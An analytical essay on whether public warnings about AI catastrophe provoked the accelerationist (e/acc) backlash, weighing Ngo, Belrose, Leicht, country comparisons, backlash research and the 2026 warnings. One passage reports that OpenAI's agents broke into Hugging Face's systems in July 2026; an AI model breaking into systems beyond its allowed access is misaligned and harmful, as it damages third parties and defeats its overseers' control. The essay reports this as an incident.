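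The worry that alarm could backfire is older than e/acc. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) listed several ways in which public discussion of AI catastrophe could go wrong. One was alarmism, where people stop listening because too many warnings have turned out to be unreasonable. Another was politicisation, where opinions about AI become tied to party loyalty, as opinions about climate change have in the United States. The paper also cited research suggesting that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist, so fear of a backlash can distort discussion too. Neither alarmism nor politicisation is quite the same as backlash, because people who have stopped listening don't organise, and parties can divide over a subject without anyone founding a movement.

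### Backlash cost as a subtraction

The backlash cost of an alarm is a difference between two quantities:

backlash cost = opposition with the alarm − opposition without the alarm

Suppose someone added up all the accelerationist followers, money and lobbying and got a total of 100 units. The figures here are invented, and a researcher could in principle measure only the first column of numbers.

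| View | Opposition with the alarm | Opposition without it | Backlash cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm created the opposition | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The alarm enlarged the opposition | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| The opposition would have come anyway | 100 | 90 | 10 |

All three views start from the same 100 units, so a longer list of e/acc's followers and donors would not help anyone choose between them. The founding of e/acc in May 2022 rules out the view that there would have been zero without the alarm, but very little else. A handful of friends on Twitter might have amounted to 2 units. The alarm would then have caused the other 98, which is hardly better than 100 for someone deciding whether to sign an open letter.

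How much backlash there would have been without alarm also depends on which warnings count as alarm. If every warning since 2005 counts, the founding date of e/acc is consistent with there being no backlash without alarm, since its founders were already arguing with Yudkowsky's ideas in 2022. But a complete absence of backlash is still hard to believe, because investors who disliked regulation in general would probably have disliked AI regulation too.

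The alarm could even have reduced opposition. If the warnings persuaded engineers who would otherwise have become accelerationists, opposition without the alarm might have been 120 units, and the alarm would have lowered it by 20. This possibility gets little attention, perhaps because people who join a movement are easier to see than people who decide against joining. Even if the warnings added 60 units of opposition, that would not prove they were a mistake, because they could have produced a larger gain in public support.

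### Ngo on control and power

Richard Ngo makes the most developed case that the AI safety community enlarged its own opposition. He had argued with Yudkowsky in the MIRI dialogues and was working at OpenAI when he made it. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) calls the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to do things that increase its power, whatever their motives. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, prefer to hire people who share their concerns, and try to keep research and model weights from being released. Ngo thinks they do this more than most advocacy groups because they feel unusually responsible for the outcome and focus on elites.

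He argues that the rest of the world is wary of anyone who seems to be gathering power and mostly ignores their stated reasons. He thinks this is sensible, because people often invent such reasons afterwards. His examples of the resulting backlash include attacks on billionaire philanthropy, complaints from AI ethics researchers about whose values AI would follow, and "an accelerationist movement focused on open-source AI".

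On this account, people react more to attempts at control than to frightening predictions. That fits what e/acc's founders wrote about gatekeepers in 2022. It also fits the muted response to Stephen Hawking, who frightened many people but did not try to decide who could use an AI model.

An obvious objection is that e/acc's followers wanted AI as fast as possible and would have clashed with anyone who wanted it slower, however modest and polite. In the discussion under the post, a defender of the theory replied that a group of anonymous Twitter accounts is very different from an organised political force, and that people organise much more easily against an enemy. He mentioned flags daring the government to come and take e/acc followers' GPUs, and serious libertarians who had ignored the online jokes until SB 1047 gave them a common cause. Without AI safety as an enemy, he thought, people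 enthusiastic about innovation might have turned to something like Vivek Ramaswamy's politics, which were hostile to regulation but not much concerned with AI.

This is a good answer because he concedes the point about e/acc's founding and defends a claim about its political uptake. But when a reader asked for evidence that AI safety had driven the change, he had none he could show and relied on impressions from knowing people on both sides.

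In a later and harsher reply, a reviewer gave *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* a score of zero, arguing that American voters are already so sorted into two camps that any prominent issue will polarise them unless the electoral system changes. If so, a more cooperative tone would not have helped much. ChatGPT would also have contributed to the polarisation along with the letters, since it did at least as much to make AI prominent.

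However, the subject has become partisan more slowly than this reviewer expected. In September 2024, Bristow and colleagues observed that people on both the left and the right took uncontrollable AI seriously, and that mainstream partisan politics had not entirely taken over the dispute. Two years later, a Republican in Utah was writing a safety bill like one a Democrat had written in California.

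If Ngo is right, AI safety researchers could reduce the backlash without keeping quiet. He advises them to inform the public, to value general competence in decision-makers above agreement about AI, and to stop thinking that they personally must ensure a good outcome. Someone in the discussion suggested designing proposals to leave about a fifth of the problem unsolved, because trying to cover the last few scenarios provokes disproportionate resistance. Will Aldred drew nearly the opposite lesson, that AI safety people should get better at winning power struggles.

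### A mirror image of effective altruism

A critic of e/acc who wrote about the unmasking of Verdon in December 2023 thought the movement had become an inverted copy of effective altruism. He compared it to Waluigi, Luigi's spiteful counterpart in Nintendo's games. He thought this explained why e/acc's followers ask people whether they are for acceleration or are "decels", as if nobody could love technology in general but fear one kind. He pointed out that most people who worry about AI catastrophe, himself included, are keen on nuclear power and almost every other technology.

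The name and much of the rhetoric support him. But the two movements agree on more than they would if one were the inverse of the other. Many people in both are willing to value nonhuman minds, and Verdon says he wants more consciousness in the universe. They disagree about whether markets will keep AI friendly, which is a question of fact.

Even if e/acc is a parody that inverts effective altruism, it need not be a response to alarm about AI. Effective altruism was rich and fashionable in early 2022, so it was well known enough to parody, and e/acc's founders could have mocked its billionaires or its moralising even if its members had never mentioned AI. The critic was also describing e/acc two weeks after the fight over OpenAI's board, when hostility was high.

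### Belrose's other meaning of "backfire"

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the open-source group EleutherAI, argues that a pause in AI development would itself make a catastrophe more likely (Belrose, 2023). By "backfire" she means these effects of a pause, not a backlash against alarm. She argues that researchers would learn less about controlling AI because they could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4. Some development would move underground or to countries with weaker rules. When the pause ended, AI might improve so suddenly that nobody had time to correct its faults.

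That last danger comes from computer chips. Most proposals for a pause, including the 2023 letter, would restrict training models but let companies keep improving hardware. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it had since 2006. A dollar would then buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. Developers could use all of it as soon as governments lifted the ban.

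Political backlash is one of many consequences she lists. She expects a culture war over when to lift the pause, in which neither side would understand the research. But that could happen only after a government had imposed a pause, and none has. Most of her argument would hold even if every voter supported a pause and e/acc did not exist. Her essay therefore doesn't show that the pause letter created accelerationists, because it is about the effects of a pause rather than the effects of calling for one.

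Belrose's critics answered her on the policy. In the exchange over *AI pause will likely backfire*, one objected that a pause could be a stopgap while countries worked out stronger international regulation. She replied that calling it a stopgap does not guarantee that an agreement will follow, and asked what would happen if none did. Another reader, replying to her on LessWrong, disputed her view that advocates of a pause carry the burden of proof, arguing that most technologies have practically no chance of causing a catastrophe. That reader thought the crux was whether other countries would join.

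One commenter in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a forum thread started by a campaigner for a pause, suggested a different reason why people turned against regulation. Some had supported AI regulation while it was remote and they could imagine it working perfectly, the commenter thought, but found it much less attractive once it became likely and they considered how governments had handled Covid or tried to ban TikTok. If so, these people became opponents without changing their minds about the danger. Warnings would have contributed only by making legislation more likely, and anything else that made it more likely would have had the same effect.

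### Opposition that would have come anyway

In The New Atlantis, Asparouhova argues that e/acc is a response to years of criticism of the whole tech industry. If she is right, the warnings about AI were only the latest part of what provoked it, which is a reason to think that the baseline was high.

Her history supports this. Technologists have usually defended their work against outsiders who feared it. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, and programmers campaigned for the right to share it. Open-source programmers also refused to accept liability for what other people did with their code. E/acc's resistance to rules is therefore ordinary, while the warnings some AI developers gave about their own inventions need explaining.

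Grievance over the techlash can explain why people were ready to join e/acc, but not why they joined when they did. The techlash began in about 2016, but nobody named e/acc until 2022, and famous investors took it up only in 2023. Something else must have prompted them to join then, possibly ChatGPT or the alarm. Asparouhova herself does not treat the alarm as irrelevant.

Leicht makes a more political version of the argument in *The Devil You Know*. He asks why members of the "tech right", such as David Sacks, attack AI safety advocates more than they attack populists who want to protect jobs and who like technology much less. He thinks quarrels within Silicon Valley and past mistakes by the safety movement are part of the answer. But he adds that attacking safety advocates is politically safe, because there are "no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators". If Sacks had been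 as dismissive of worries about jobs or children, he would have made enemies of powerful Republicans.

On this view, the alarm may have changed whom the opposition targeted more than how large it was. To use invented numbers again, investors and officials might have put 90 units of effort into fighting AI rules in any case. Without the alarm, perhaps 10 of those units would have been aimed at AI safety and the rest at trade unions, copyright holders and privacy campaigners, while with it, perhaps 60 would have been aimed at AI safety. Comparing total resistance to regulation with and without the alarm would then show almost no backlash, even though people who work on AI safety would have good reason to feel they had suffered one.

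Leicht holds the alarm partly responsible for the backlash, because people have to be visible before anyone can gain by attacking them. He has also warned advocates against becoming more visible. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, written in September 2025, predicts that a deliberate effort to build a popular movement will make the policy debate worse. He does not object to ordinary citizens speaking up.

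### Applying four tests

Nobody can rerun 2023 without the letters, but people who hold these views should expect different things from the record.

If the alarm enlarged e/acc, accelerationist writing after March 2023 should have turned on the people giving warnings. Some of it did. Andreessen devoted most of his June essay to them, whereas AI safety had taken up about a fifth of the founders' 2022 notes. But he gave the subject a smaller share of his October manifesto, and his firm left it out of its political agenda the following year. Attacks on the alarm were therefore most prominent in the middle of 2023 and became less so as accelerationists approached power. Only some of the ordinary followers described by The Independent were mainly concerned with regulation and "doomers". Lists of enemies are also weak evidence of motive, because writers choose enemies their readers already dislike.

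A second test is whether opposition rose after each warning. The warnings of 2014 and 2015 produced no organised opposition. The first prominent critics of the pause letter were AI ethics researchers, though Computing also quotes Aaron Levie of Box complaining that the letter contained "no literal proposals". Andreessen's essay came three weeks after senators discussed licensing and a week after the extinction statement. The largest campaign followed the introduction of SB 1047, which contained legal duties and penalties.

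Opposition thus tended to grow when a rule became likely, and frightening language alone had much less effect. This pattern rests on only five or six events, though, and anyone looking for it already knows how they turned out. New AI models also came out so often in these years that almost any burst of accelerationist activity followed both a warning and a product launch. A proper test would need weekly counts of profiles, donations and lobbying from a period when some launches and warnings happened separately.

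Comparing countries might help show whether alarm alone causes backlash. In Britain, the government itself raised the alarm. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in October 2023 that in the most extreme cases humanity might lose control of AI completely. His government also hosted the Bletchley Park summit and set up an AI Safety Institute. If alarm were enough to produce an accelerationist movement, Britain should have had a strong one.

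The reaction in Britain was much milder. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee complained in *Large language models and generative AI* that the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety and might miss an economic opportunity. The Labour government elected that summer had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but its AI plan of January 2025 was mostly about growth. A month later the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris summit. Britain also has vigorous campaigners for economic growth, but they focus mostly on planning laws, energy and housing. No British equivalent of e/acc or Leading the Future became prominent.

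In France, by contrast, fear of extinction had a smaller place in politics, but the government still joined Germany and Italy in November 2023 in resisting binding rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. The French start-up Mistral had lobbied against those rules. Having a promising national company seems to have mattered more in this case than how much people warned about AI.

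These comparisons favour the view that opposition accompanies money and proposed rules. They are far from conclusive, because Britain has less venture capital than the United States and strict limits on campaign spending. British engineers who liked e/acc could also join the American movement on Twitter, so the two countries are not independent cases.

The last test is whether the people who paid for the opposition already held their views. Most of them did, as their record on cryptocurrency and Andreessen's 2020 essay show. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses a similar question, whether talk of extinction has given technology executives too much influence over AI policy. It argues that one must first establish that executives are prominent and then ask separately whether such talk made them so. It concludes that their prominence probably comes from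 power and resources they already had.

The same goes for Andreessen, although the alarm may still have affected how much he spent and when, since investors have many opinions they never pay to promote. The evidence about funders is therefore strong evidence against a figure near 100, but much weaker evidence about whether it was 10 or 60.

### The warnings of 2026

A new round of warnings between July and September 2026 provides a second case. It included an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Dario Amodei of Anthropic published on 12 September. Amodei asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for international cooperation. He committed Anthropic to taking in outside evaluators whatever its competitors did.

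The reaction divided people differently than in 2023. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Less than three years earlier, accelerationists had celebrated Altman's return to OpenAI as a victory over the doomers. Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, but also said that Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety and security reasons.

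The White House responded twice within about two weeks. Axios reported that Trump rejected guardrails on AI, saying that the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies that provides for internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). He vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

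Trump would very probably have opposed binding rules in September 2026 even if Amodei had written nothing. He had repealed Biden's AI order twenty months earlier and had spent much of the time since trying to override state laws. This suggests that little of his first response was backlash against what Amodei wrote. The accord is harder to attribute. It could be a concession to the warnings, or a way for the companies and the White House to avoid legislation.

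The reaction may also have been milder than in 2023 because an actual incident had already happened. In July, before Amodei wrote, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The people who signed the pause letter in 2023 were warning about things that had not happened yet. Amodei's critics had to explain the break-in, which may have discouraged them more than his warning provoked them.

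No new accelerationist movement appeared that autumn, and one of Leading the Future's donors withdrew in October. But that covers only a few months, and the campaign against SB 1047 peaked more than a year after the pause letter, so a reaction to the warnings of 2026 could still come.

### Research on backlash in other movements

Sociologists and political scientists have studied backlash in other movements, with results that bear on different parts of this dispute.

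In *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity*, Meyer and Staggenborg (1996) proposed three conditions for a movement to acquire an organised opponent. The movement must show signs of success, its aims must threaten some group's interests, and the opponents must have political allies available. They supported this theory with historical examples, such as the American conflict over abortion, but did not test it statistically.

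Those conditions describe AI policy in 2023 and 2024 quite well. Campaigners had won a presidential order and a serious bill in California, start-ups and their investors thought they would lose money, and Republican politicians were willing to help. The conditions also fit the lack of organised opposition to Hawking in 2014. They fit the founding of e/acc badly, because in May 2022 AI safety had money and some influence over laboratories but no prospect of legislation. Signs of success and threatened interests are also fairly easy to find once a countermovement exists, so the theory is hard to refute with a single case.

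If Meyer and Staggenborg are right, organised opposition is partly a sign that a campaign is succeeding. A campaign could avoid opposition by never threatening anyone's interests, but it would be unlikely to change anything.

The best evidence that people exaggerate backlash comes from gay rights. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) tested the common belief that victories for gay people turn the public against them. It used online experiments in which only some participants learned about advances in gay rights, and it compared attitudes before and after the US Supreme Court's June 2013 rulings on same-sex marriage. It found no drop in support or rise in hostility among the general public, groups already inclined to dislike gay people, or people whose personalities might make them lash out.

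This is a warning against assuming that backlash happened because it sounds plausible. But the study measured the opinions of ordinary people, and accelerationism has never depended on them. Three couples or individuals can finance a super PAC without any change in public opinion. *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (2021), a later book by the same researchers, argues that much of what looks like popular backlash is the work of organised elites, which is closer to what happened with AI. Opinions about AI are also newer than opinions about homosexuality, and probably easier to change in either direction.

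*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) studied whether extremists damage the moderates on their own side. Its two online experiments, on animal rights and climate change, had 2,772 participants in total. The researchers described a moderate group to participants and varied the description of a more radical one. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, made the moderate group look more reasonable by comparison, and participants supported it more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

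Yudkowsky's article in *Time* made extreme demands, but writing for a magazine is not an extreme tactic, so the experiments give no reason to think that he made the pause letter look moderate. Andreessen instead used him to make everyone who gave a warning look extreme. The experimenters told participants clearly which group was moderate and which was radical, whereas a real opponent has good reason to blur the difference. The experiments also measured support for the moderates, so they do not show whether radicals help the other side raise money and recruit.

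### Acceleration as a cause of alarm

E/acc could also increase alarm about AI, as Grimes suggested in March 2023 when she warned the movement's founders that their rhetoric was driving calls for regulation. The New Atlantis also quotes her as saying that the rhetoric was making people "panic at non-profits" and that "Powerful people are watching this."

Grimes knew people on both sides and was well placed to notice such a reaction. But she did not name any organisation that had changed its plans because of e/acc, and it is unclear from the essay whether she spoke before or after the pause letter. The letter blames a race between AI laboratories and does not mention accelerationists. Since few people outside Twitter had heard of e/acc that month, its jokes can have added only a little to the alarm.

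If she was even partly right, the subtraction is more complicated. A warning provokes an accelerationist, who says something that frightens a campaigner into asking for a stricter law. Removing the original warning would remove some of the opposition and some of the later warnings it provoked. People on each side can sincerely believe that they are only responding to the other.

By 2025 accelerationists had far more power to frighten people than they had when Grimes spoke. Leicht warned that Leading the Future could not simply repeat what Fairshake had done for crypto, because most voters have no strong feelings about crypto but do care about jobs, children and electricity bills. A candidate attacked by a technology-funded committee can present the attack as a reason to vote for him. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht also argued that every month of successful obstruction would make the eventual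 rules worse. He expected the pro-AI side to have no allies left by 2028, outflanked on the left and the right by "the populist backlash it failed to contain".

The elections of November 2026 only partly support his view. Being a target was not enough for Alex Bores to win his primary, but Byron Donalds endorsed state regulation even though the committee supported him.
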